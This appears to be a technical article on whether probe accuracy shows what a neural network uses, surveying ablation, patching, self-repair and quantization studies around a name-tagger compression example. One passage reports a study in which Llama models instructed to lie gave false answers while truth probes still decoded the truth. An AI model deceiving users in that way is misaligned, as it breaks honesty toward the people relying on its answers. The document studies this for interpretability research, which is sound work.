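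In one typical network, the probe scored 81.0% when the network was trained on the past-tense data and 81.1% when it was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would score 50%. Results for singular and plural nouns were similar. Probe accuracy therefore did not show whether the task needed the property.

Most of the information about tense came from the networks' starting word vectors, which were trained earlier on other text. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy fell to 61–64%, again about the same for both kinds of training data. A BERT model fine-tuned to tag names also retains a lot of information from its earlier training, so probes may find many properties in it that aren't needed for tagging.

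In an artificial version of the task, the networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* into half the strings at random. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the answer. They detected it less accurately in networks with smaller hidden states, which did the task just as well.

These experiments show that networks keep information their task doesn't require, but not that a network trained on ordinary sentences ignores tense, which may be useful for processing them. To test whether it ignores tense, an experimenter has to change the network's hidden states.

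### Erasing grammar and names from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties from BERT-base's final hidden states and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier for a property, with weight matrix W, and replaced each hidden state h with

h′ = Ph, where WP = 0.

The projection P removes every direction that the classifier reads. This step was repeated with new classifiers until none did much better than always guessing the most common label. A control removed the same number of random directions instead. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

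| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed (of 768) | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical dependencies | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Starts of phrases | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
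| Ends of phrases | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could read phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet erasing that information did not harm the model. Across six properties, they found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasing the property, though with so few properties only a very strong correlation would be detectable.

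The result for phrase boundaries applies to the last layer, in a test where the input included each word BERT had to predict. When those words were hidden, erasing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point. Erasing them from the middle layers lowered accuracy more, with the largest effects at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and layer 6 for phrase ends. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and no longer need them at the end.

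Erasing name information did the most damage at layer 4 when the words were hidden and at layer 11 when they were visible, with a loss of 31 points at layer 11. The result with visible words is closer to the company's case because a tagger sees the words it labels, although the model here output words rather than name tags. The July probe map peaked for names at layer 5, so a plan based on it would have rounded layer 11 to 2 bits.

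Erasing a property early may look harmless only because later layers restore it. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Erasing them in the second half of the network lowered those scores by 17 to 46 points. This is evidence against the July argument's premise that later layers read information but don't rebuild it. However, the method removes only what a linear classifier can read, so the later layers may have converted the remaining information back into a linear form.

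The larger drops in the table partly reflect how much the method removes. With 738 of 768 directions gone, little information of any kind remains. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for dependencies and both sets of parts of speech. For dependencies and the 45 part-of-speech tags, they found that removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones, so the original method gave no evidence that the model uses those two properties.

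Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried LEACE, which removes all linear information about a property, here using only one direction per tag. Erasing the 45 part-of-speech tags this way lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 71%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. BERT therefore uses parts of speech, but most of the 82-point drop in the original experiment apparently came from losing other information. They didn't retest names, for which the original method removed 133 directions, so part of that 11-point drop may also have come from losing other information.

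### Matching brackets

Nested brackets allow a more controlled test because the experimenter can compute exactly what information the task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model needs the type of the last bracket still open. It doesn't need the depth (the number of open brackets) or the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. Linear probes still partly recovered both, with predictions that had a correlation of 0.67 with true depth and 0.35 with true distance.

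Removing the depth directions from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy in versions of the task with up to 40 bracket types and 18 levels of nesting. Removing two distance directions had no measurable effect either, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 points. Blocking the attention connection from a closing bracket's position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart by 0.967, from almost 1 to nearly zero. Blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014.

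The models clearly depend on that connection, which carried about 98% of the attention weight at those positions. The evidence that they ignore depth and distance is weaker. The probes read the hidden state after the last layer, when attention has already found the matching bracket. If the experimenters removed the directions at that point too, the removal could not have affected that step, just as rounding layer 9 of BERT can't affect a probe at layer 5.

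Sharma and colleagues conclude that attention probably does use the decoded directions. They removed the probe's directions from both the query and the key, the two vectors that attention compares to compute its weights, and the weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. But they report no random-direction control for this test, and random directions did heavy damage elsewhere in the study.

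Another result suggests that removing directions was a poor test in these models. A probe could read the type of the last open bracket from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, and the model can't answer without knowing that type. But removing the direction for the type did far less harm than blocking the connection. The output layer computes its answer from the same hidden state, so the type must have survived there in some other form. Because removing directions mostly fails to detect information the model certainly needs, it can't establish that the model ignores depth.

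The models were also tiny, with one attention head per layer, and in one training run the matching happened in a different layer. The small bracket model that Jiang studied lost nearly a third of its accuracy without its depth direction, so even for brackets, whether a model uses depth information depends on the model and the task.

### Counting objects

Huang and Chang found mismatches in both directions in their counting network. The twelve-layer network counts up to ten black shapes on a grid and made no errors on test images. In one experiment, they ran it on an image with shapes A and B and on a copy without B. They then inserted the hidden state of A's patch from the two-shape run at the same place and layer in the one-shape run. The patch shows the same shape in both images, but inserting its hidden state in a middle layer changed the answer from 1 to 2.

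| Token and layers | Can a linear probe read the total count? | Does replacing the hidden state change the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape patches, middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape patches, last | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS, middle | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS, last | Yes | Yes |

The middle patches may contain a rough count that a probe for the exact number misses. Inserting one shape's patch from a four-shape image into a one-shape image raised the model's answer to 2 but never to 4. An engineer relying on the probe would have seen little reason to preserve the information in these patches, even though the model's answer depended on it.

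By the last layer, the patches can't affect the answer, because the network reads it from CLS alone. The more informative result is that replacing CLS in the middle layers had no effect, probably because later attention kept writing information from the patches into it. An engineer who saw probe accuracy on CLS level off in the middle layers might round the later layers heavily, even though they were still moving the count from the patches to CLS. The evidence comes from one network and 20 image pairs.

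### Which parts of a truth probe matter

A direction can affect a model's answers even if some parts of it have no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines which parts of a truth direction from Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, were responsible for its effect. The model was prompted to label factual statements incorrectly, and removing the direction changed 18.1% of its answers.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, which had 16,384 entries here. Each direction dᵢ has a strength fᵢ, and each pair is called a feature. For a probe with direction w,

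w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

The experimenters ranked the features by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely each one lines up with the probe. They then ranked the same features by how much a small change in fᵢ affected the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would have given fewer than one.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly for the probe but not for the model changed only 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score almost five times as much as removing the shared ones. If rounding damaged mainly the probe-only features, the probe would indicate serious harm while most answers stayed the same.

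The difference was smaller when the experimenters chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%, so the probe-only features had some effect. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model more truthful. In one test, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

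### Between the probe and the answer

A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks some information or that the information never reaches its output. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tried to separate these cases by adding a measurement between the probe and the answer. They applied the model's own output layer, which normally turns the last hidden state into word scores, to the hidden states at every layer. Since this involves no training on the task, a good result can't come from a probe learning the task. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the output layer isn't trained to read earlier states.

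The 48 test items, in English, Chinese and German, used sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one leaving, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. Picking the nearest noun gives the right answer only for the first kind. The table shows accuracy for five of the seven models.

| Model | Model's own answers | Output layer, at its best layer | Probe, at its best layer |
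| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 59% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 51% | 67% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 57% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemma-4 E4B, base | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 79% | 100% |

No model answered direct questions more accurately than a probe did. The gap was widest in the small instruction-tuned Qwen model, which answered only 25% of direct questions about "promised" sentences correctly, while a probe scored 90%.

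The comparison favours this order, however, because the first column averages two question formats, while the other two take the best result from many layers. If the answers from 28 layers were independent random guesses on 48 two-way questions, the best layer would score about 64% on average. Some of the output-layer results are barely higher.

The probes in the smaller models also seem to have learned particular verbs. A probe can score well just by associating "promised" with the first noun. When Lu and colleagues tested probes for "promised" sentences on verbs absent from the probes' training data, accuracy fell by at least 30 points in all six smaller models. This leaves open whether those models represented the grammatical relation at all.

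Qwen3-14B passed this test, with probe accuracy falling only from 96% to 94%. In one question format, the model answered correctly for only 58% of "promised" sentences, but in two other versions, which averaged over both orders of the options, it answered correctly for 94% and 96%. The model could evidently use the information when the question had a suitable form, so the remaining gap is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

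Lu and colleagues also found that information may affect the output later than a probe map suggests. They replaced hidden states with those from similar sentences and measured how often this corrected the answer. In the two instruction-tuned Qwen models, replacement helped most about ten layers after the probe peak. In the smaller one, the probe peaked at layer 16 and replacement helped most at layer 26. Protecting only the layers up to the probe peak would leave those later layers exposed to compression. In the two base models, replacement helped most at or just after the peak, but no layers before the peak were tested, so an earlier layer might work better.

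Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction, by contrast, corrected no answers. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a similar result in six Pythia models at eight stages of training. Probes could read the target property almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps, but pushing along their direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. These failures are weak evidence that a model ignores a property. Training fits a probe's direction to separate the classes while avoiding noise, and moving along that direction can produce hidden states unlike any that real sentences produce.

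### When probes find what a model uses

Probes sometimes find directions that a model depends on. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". BERT chose the right form 98.6% of the time. They trained linear classifiers to tell singular subjects from plural ones, then moved BERT's final hidden state across the classifiers' boundaries. BERT then chose the wrong form almost every time, as one would expect if it used those directions.

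The match between what a probe can read and what a model uses can also vary between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions that encode a concept's broader category also control which words a model predicts. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both decoding and control, while Qwen3-14B often showed good decoding but weak control. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports that in Chameleon-7B, removing the direction that separates text from images had the largest effect at layer 5. The direction was perfectly readable there, but readability alone didn't single out that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that interventions have confirmed several other directions that researchers first found with probes.

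Choosing features by both their alignment with the probe and their activity can narrow the gap. A feature may align closely with a probe but rarely be active, so fᵢ(w·dᵢ) is usually zero and removing the feature usually has no effect. The Gemma experimenters therefore also chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score. Removing these changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features and 18.1% for the whole direction. The selection used no information about the model's answers, so this result is good evidence that probes can be used to find the features that affect those answers, though it comes from only one layer of one model.

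### Why deleting a direction can mislead

Deleting a property is less reliable than changing its value. Canby and colleagues compared the two using the same kind of linear classifiers in BERT's last layer. They scored interventions from 0 to 1 on completeness (how fully an intervention changes the intended property, according to a separately trained probe) and selectivity (how little it changes another property).

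| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the subject's number | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Switch singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 |

For a property with two values, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, a completeness of 0.33 means that the separate probe still gave one value a probability of about 83%, on average. If the model can also still distinguish the two values, a small effect on its answers doesn't show that it ignores the property. But the probe's confidence may be unreliable here. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so deletion creates hidden states that neither the probe nor BERT encountered in training. Switching produces hidden states closer to those of an ordinary sentence in which "boys" has replaced "boy".

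Deleting a probe's direction can also exaggerate how much a model uses a property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that even under conditions that favoured learning only the intended concept, a trained probe gave some weight to other features. Deleting its direction therefore removes part of those features too, which may be enough to lower the model's performance. Deleting random directions as a control doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't damage the same features.

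For the name tagger, the company could avoid both problems by swapping hidden states between real sentences. It would take one sentence in which "Toronto" is a city and another in which it is a hockey team, swap the word's hidden states at layer 5, and check whether the final labels swap too. If they did, the later layers would be using information in that state. If they didn't, those layers might be recomputing the meaning from the rest of the sentence, and rounding their weights to 2 bits would be risky. Even if the labels swapped every time, the test wouldn't show how few bits the later layers need, because compression changes the weights and swapping hidden states doesn't.

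## What damage from compression shows about use

Rounding layer 9 of the company's name tagger to 2 bits is an intervention, like ablation and activation patching, because it changes the inside of the model and leaves the text alone. But it changes so much at once that, whether the tagger stops finding names or its labels stay the same, further tests are needed to tell whether the model was using information about names at that layer.

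### Rounding compared with ablation and patching

Interventions differ in their strength, in how precisely they hit a target, and in whether they change one property without changing others.

| Intervention | What sets its strength | What it changes | Does it single out one property? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a direction | How far the hidden state extends along that direction | One direction at one layer | Roughly, if the direction encodes little else |
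| Removing an attention head or a layer | How much the component normally adds | Everything that component computes | No |
| Activation patching | How much the two inputs' hidden states differ | One hidden state | Yes, if the inputs differ only in that property |
| Rounding a layer | The number of bits, the rounding method and the input | Everything the layer computes, on every token | No |

A short calculation shows how imprecise rounding is. Let E hold the rounding errors in the layer's last weight matrix, and suppose they are independent with variance σ². For an input x, the error along any direction p of length 1 has the expected square

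E[(p·Ex)²] = σ²‖x‖²,

where the outer E[ ] stands for an average. This is the same for every direction. In BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, the direction that a probe reads therefore receives 1/768 of the total squared error. Removing that direction would put the whole change there. When a rounded layer spoils the labels, nearly all of the error lies in directions that the probe ignores, and any of them could be responsible.

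Error in some directions does much more damage than the same amount of error in others. *KLI-Quant* (2026) describes an experiment on a diffusion model, which generates its output by gradually removing noise. The experimenters divided each layer's output into 16 sets of directions and added random error of the same size to one set at a time. Within a layer, the most harmful set did up to 4.4 times as much damage as the least harmful, though the median ratio was only 1.75. Repeating the test on one set with new random numbers changed the damage by at most a factor of 1.2, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

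Models can also differ in robustness when their rounding errors are equally large. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) reports that training a model to cope with rounding made it far more robust, and that adding a "quantization vector" from a model for another task to a model's weights also improved robustness. Both methods left the relative size of the rounding error essentially unchanged. The paper suggests, but does not test, that adding the vector moves the error into directions to which the loss is less sensitive. If so, a layer may survive rounding because the error happens to fall in harmless directions, even though the model depends heavily on the layer.

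Ablation isn't as well controlled as it looks either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that experimenters usually leave its strength to the data. Take a neuron whose activity is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one. If a is its activity on the current statement, m the midpoint between the two, and v the value that the experimenter forces on it, the dose is

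dose = (v − m) / (a − m).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps them. The neuron's value is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero is a common way to "remove" it, but on the true statement this is a dose of (0 − 4)/(5 − 4) = −4, four times the dose that swaps true and false. On the false statement the dose is (0 − 4)/(3 − 4) = +4, which exaggerates the neuron's signal.

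Rounding to a single bit-width has the same weakness. The engineer chooses the number of bits, but the resulting change in any one property depends on the weights and the text.

### Four outcomes and their rival explanations

Suppose a probe could detect names from the original tagger's hidden states after layer 9. The engineer rounds that layer, trains a new probe on the rounded tagger's hidden states, and measures the accuracy of the rounded tagger's labels. A new probe is needed because the old one could fail just because the hidden states have shifted.

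| | Labels as good as before | Labels worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Names still decodable** | The error is too small to matter, or the model has a wide margin, or it doesn't need what layer 9 adds | Later layers read names from other directions, or can't adapt to the shift as the new probe did, or the rounding broke something else that the labels need |
| **Names no longer decodable** | The model doesn't use names at this layer, or reads them in a non-linear form, or gets them by another route | The model uses names at this layer, or a few extreme weights ruined its rounding, or general disruption destroyed both |

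Compressing a layer can be harmless even if the model uses that layer. At 8 bits, the error is so small that nearly every layer can be compressed without harm, including those the model can't do without. A wide margin has the same effect at lower bit-widths.

Damage from compression is just as ambiguous as evidence of use. A layer may fail at 2 bits because a few extreme weights make the rounding of the rest coarser. An engineer can test for this by rounding the layer's weights in smaller groups or keeping the extreme weights at 16 bits. If the damage disappears, it came mostly from the rounding method.

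In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) show how much the compression method can matter. They asked versions of Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether statements were true. On statements containing "not", the original scored 93.2%. One 2-bit version scored 92.0%, and another, which stored its weights in a different format, scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing. Both versions came from the same model, so the difference between their scores comes from how it was compressed. An experimenter who tested only the second version might have concluded that 2-bit weights destroy something the model needs to handle negation.

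General disruption is the hardest explanation to exclude. Damage supports the claim that the model uses a property only to the extent that damage would be less likely if it didn't:

odds of use after the test = odds before × P(damage if used) / P(damage if not used).

Suppose that rounding a layer to 2 bits spoils the labels 95% of the time if the model uses names there, and 90% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing the damage then multiplies the odds that the model uses names there by only 1.06. A more selective result, such as harm to names but not to parts of speech, might have probabilities of 60% and 10%, which would multiply the odds by six. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why severe damage at 2 bits can be nearly worthless as evidence.

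If a probe couldn't read the property even before rounding, the same explanations apply, but probe accuracy can't help to choose between them.

### Backup routes and counterweights

A component can also look unnecessary because later parts of the network compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this "self-repair" in Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts whose answer is a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the word the model had originally ranked first.

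A later attention layer often added more than before, and the late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

If a layer adds D to the score of the right word and the rest of the network restores a share c, removing the layer lowers the score by

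(1 − c)D.

With D = 10 and c = 0.7, the right word's score falls by 3. If that word was 4 points ahead of the next-highest word, and the other word's score stays the same, the answer doesn't change. Someone who counted only wrong answers would conclude that the model's largest single contribution was unnecessary. McGrath and colleagues caution that a component may be important even if removing it has only a small effect.

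*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to individual attention heads and the full range of the models' training text. Many later layers in different models showed self-repair, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its amount varied between heads, so an engineer can't correct for it by assuming a standard reduction of 70%.

The word "repair" suggests that spare parts switch on when something breaks. Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they tested on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer when it judged whether a statement was true. They changed the dose on these neurons in steps and measured how much other directions, further on in the network, contributed to the answer. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution followed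 a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose.

The first term doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is a constant for each direction. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. It was negative in 52 of them, so these directions act as counterweights, pushing back more strongly when the core neurons push harder towards an answer. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at the half-steps fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91.

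On this account, the network may contain no second copy of the lost information. Suppose the core neurons add 10 to the right answer's score and the counterweights subtract 7 in response. Removing the core signal also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 3, as in the self-repair example. The evidence is limited to one true-or-false task and one circuit in the small model GPT-2, and the experimenters chose directions associated with words such as "true" and "wrong". The proportion of counterweights could be quite different in other tasks or models.

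The two accounts imply different effects from rounding. If backups switch on only after a large failure, a small rounding error may reach the output in full. Counterweights that respond in proportion would offset the same share of a small error as of a large one, provided that the error lies along the signal they oppose. They could make a layer seem to tolerate rounding at several bit-widths, but only until the engineer rounds the counterweights too.

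To test whether later layers compensate for damage to layer 9, an engineer can round layer 9 alone, then layers 10 to 12 alone, then all four together. If rounding all four does much more harm than the two separate effects added together, that would suggest the later layers had been compensating. It could also mean that two errors, each too small to change a label alone, were large enough to change it together. Recording the scores behind the labels helps to separate these cases, because an error too small to change a label can still change the scores.

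### Probing a model after compressing it

Only a few experiments measure both what a probe can read and what the model does after compression. The one by Fu and colleagues is the closest to the name tagger because it rounded weights. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B and in a 4-bit version of it, and tested each probe on a topic absent from its training data. In both models, probe accuracy rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off near 100%. The models' own accuracy on simple statements was also similar, at 97.2% for the original and 95.1% for the 4-bit version.

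The information stayed decodable and the answers stayed good, so this result doesn't show whether the models used the information. Fu and colleagues also instructed the models to lie. Many answers became false while the probes remained about as accurate as before, but this also happened in the original model. The instruction caused the gap between probe and answer, so the gap isn't evidence about the effects of rounding.

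Two of the other three combinations in the table appear in a study of a different kind of compression. In one, answers stay good while probes get worse, and in the other, answers fail while probes still work. When a language model writes text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them for attention. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, so many systems discard entries to save memory.

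In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) discarded between 10% and 90% of the key-value cache entries in five Llama and Qwen models. They asked questions about invented people and organisations, so the models had to find the answers in the text. At each level of compression, they trained new linear probes to predict the type of the answer, such as a person or a location, from hidden states pooled from several layers.

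With moderate compression, probe scores often fell while the answers stayed accurate. On short templated biographies, for example, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept F1 scores above 90% until about 40% of the entries were removed. Near 90% removal, the models began to invent answers much more often, even though probes could still decode some answer types well. People remained easy to decode, but animals and other creatures became hard to decode early on.

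Ananthanarayanan and colleagues explain the sudden failure by redundancy between attention heads. Each head keeps its own selection of entries, and the model can still find a token if at least one useful head has kept it. If k heads could each supply the token and each keeps it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If eight heads discard entries independently, the chance that at least one of them keeps a given token is 99.6% when half of the entries remain and 57% when a tenth remain. The model can therefore lose answers suddenly even when entries are removed gradually. In the experiment, invented answers became more common as more of the tokens containing the answer disappeared from every head. The independence assumption is doubtful because heads may well discard the same tokens, which would make the model fail at lighter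 compression than these figures suggest.

The probe results are weaker evidence than they appear. The word "where" in a question is enough to show that the answer is a location, so a probe could stay accurate even if the model had lost all information about the correct city. The early fall in probe scores is more informative, because it suggests that the models could answer without having the answer type in an easily readable form. However, pooling several layers makes it impossible to tell which layer lost the information.

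Discarding entries leaves every weight intact but prevents attention from using specific tokens, which vary from text to text. Rounding keeps every token available but slightly changes how the model processes all of them. The failure near 90% removal therefore doesn't show how many bits a layer needs.

### Small students that keep broad concepts

Distillation trains a smaller network, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) distilled Pythia-410M into five students. All had the original's 24 layers, but their hidden states ranged in length from 128 numbers to the original's 1,024. Sarkar and Deka then trained probes on layer 12 of the original and of three students to detect six broad features of a passage.

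| Feature | Probe accuracy, original | Probe accuracy, narrowest student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Is in French | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Contains code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Is about sports | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Is a legal text | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Is a medical text | 97.6% | 97.1% |

The average change was 1.27 points, up or down. With 800 test passages for each feature, changes of a point or two could easily be noise. The paper describes this student as compressed 81-fold, but the parameter counts it reports, 405 million and 18 million, give a factor of about 23.

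The students were clearly worse at imitating the original's predictions. Their loss, measured as KL divergence per token, levelled off at 1.320 for the narrowest student and 0.586 for the widest. Sarkar and Deka attribute the difference to lost detail. They estimate that the original represents about 28,700 features at layer 12 and that a hidden state of 128 numbers has room for only 3,446 of them. Hundreds of features may indicate that a text is in French, so a probe can still recognise French after most of them are gone, but the loss also depends on all the other features.

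This is a plausible reason for a probe to miss serious damage, and it would apply to any probe for a broad property. But limited space in the hidden states can't explain the whole loss. The widest student has hidden states as long as the original's and could in principle copy it exactly, yet its loss was 0.586. Sarkar and Deka treat this loss as a fixed baseline, but too little training may account for some of it, since another 10,000 training steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%.

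The six features are also easy to detect. The probes use an average over the whole passage, and a few common words are enough to identify French. A student with random weights would be a useful control, since probes can score well on untrained networks.

A rounded model keeps its original layers and has to run with the errors that rounding adds to them, while a student is a new network whose layers were trained together at their new size. The student's high probe scores show that a small network can learn to represent these features, but they don't show whether the features would survive rounding in the original model.

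### A stronger test

The company could test whether damage to layer 9 reflects the use of names by fine-tuning one BERT model to label both names and parts of speech, then adding several controls to the basic rounding test.

The first change is to score the model's own labels after layer 12 and record the gap between the two highest label scores for each word. The gap can shrink long before any label changes, so recording it helps distinguish a layer that has no influence from one whose influence is hidden by a wide margin.

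The engineer should also try several bit-widths, such as 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Each bit removed roughly doubles the error, so these widths test the model at increasing levels of error. If the model uses names at layer 9 but has a wide margin, the labels should hold steady and then fail quickly. If the model barely depends on the layer, they may hold steady even at 2 bits. The useful widths are those where the error is large enough to matter but not so large that the whole model fails.

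Parts of speech serve as the second task. If rounding layer 9 lowers the score by 20 points on names and 3 on parts of speech, the harm isn't completely general. But names may be the more fragile task, because ambiguous names have small margins. If rounding another layer, such as layer 3, has the opposite effect and lowers the score by 4 points on names and 15 on parts of speech, the greater fragility of one task can't explain both results.

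Adding random error of the same size as the compression error tests whether the harm comes from the amount of error or its pattern. Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran this control on rounded hidden states. When they rounded the state after a single block to 3 bits, models kept 0.1% of their accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence. With Gaussian noise of the same size they kept 68%, and with the real errors given random signs they kept 70%. The damage came from the pattern of the errors. Without this control, an experimenter could have wrongly concluded that the model needs very precise hidden states.

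However, the effect of random noise of "equal size" depends on how size is defined. In another test, Sathyanarayanan and Xu rotated the inputs to every layer of Llama-3.2-3B and then rounded them to 4 bits. Of 777 questions that the original model answered correctly, the rounded model got 227 wrong. When they kept the size of each rounding error but chose its sign at random, the model got almost the same number wrong, 242. When they instead used Gaussian noise with the same overall power, which spread the error differently, it got 506 wrong. The equivalent control for weights is to keep the size of every rounding error and randomize its sign.

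Finally, the engineer can protect only the information that the probe reads. Let h be the hidden state after layer 9 in the original model, h′ the state in the rounded model, and p the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The protected state is

h* = h′ + ((h − h′)·p)p.

Restoring the correct value along the probe direction p leaves the error in all other directions. If the error is spread evenly across the 768 dimensions, this removes only 1/768 of the squared error, so any large improvement must come from the direction of the removed error, not its size. Names have several labels, so several directions need protection. The control is to protect the same number of random directions.

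A clear positive result might look like this, with invented scores:

| Layer 9 at 3 bits | Names | Parts of speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rounding | 95 | 97 |
| Rounded | 75 | 94 |
| Same errors with random signs | 76 | 94 |
| Rounded, name directions protected | 91 | 94 |
| Rounded, random directions protected | 75 | 94 |

Protection recovers (91 − 75)/(95 − 75) = 80% of the loss on names and nothing on parts of speech. This is hard to explain unless the labels depend on information in those directions. Since random signs do the same damage, the exact pattern of the rounding errors probably doesn't matter here.

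If protecting the directions a probe finds recovered nothing, the model might still use them. Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran a related test on models' ability to retrieve an item from a prompt. In the rounded Llama-3.2-3B, restoring 30 of the 672 attention heads to their original values recovered 74% of the loss in the probability of the right answer. But across three models, restoring one head at a time almost never helped, even among the 12 heads that seemed most important in each model. Names could likewise be spread over more directions than the probe finds.

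The same work shows why the comparison with random heads matters. In a version of Llama-3.2-3B with weights and layer inputs at 4 bits, keeping the most important heads at 8 bits recovered 32% of the lost retrieval accuracy. Giving the same number of extra bits to random heads recovered 15%, so nearly half of the apparent benefit didn't depend on choosing the most important heads.

A change that improves a compressed model's accuracy doesn't always repair the damage from compression. Doubling the output of 30 retrieval heads raised the accuracy of a rounded Qwen3-4B from 42% to 54%, above the original model's 52%. But the same change raised the original to 61%, so it strengthened retrieval in general and left the rounded model 7 points behind. The correction along p avoids this problem because h and h′ are identical in an unrounded model, so the formula changes nothing there.

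The company's plan to round layers 6 to 12 needs a slightly different test, because it leaves the hidden state after layer 5 intact and correcting that state would do nothing. The engineer would have to apply the correction after layer 6, then after layer 7, and so on, fitting a new probe to the original model at each layer. If correcting the state after layer 8 restores most of the labels but correcting it after layer 6 doesn't, the information about names is probably being lost in layers 7 and 8. Correcting the state after layer 12 would prove nothing, because the tagger computes its labels directly from that state, so correcting the directions it uses would automatically restore them.

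## Do probe maps beat other ways of choosing what to protect?

An engineer who can keep only a few layers at high precision has to rank all the layers, and even a rough ranking can help. A probe map would be worth using if it led to better choices than other methods, or equally good choices with less work.

The damage from rounding a layer depends on how large the rounding error is and how badly it affects the output, and a linear probe measures neither. The table compares linear probes with the main alternatives on a 32-layer model. A "run" is one pass of the whole calibration set through the model.

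| Method | What it measures at each layer | Runs | Needs labels? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | How well a classifier can read one property | 1, plus fitting 32 small classifiers | Yes |
| Hidden-state statistics | How large and how varied the hidden states are | 1 | No |
| Noise injection | How far the output moves after adding noise | 33 | No |
| Single-layer rounding | How much the score falls after rounding only that layer | 33 for one bit-width | Only if the score does |
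| Curvature | How sharply the loss rises as the weights change | Many, forward and backward | Only if the loss does |
| Gradients | Roughly how much rounding each weight changes the loss | 1, forward and backward | Only if the loss does |

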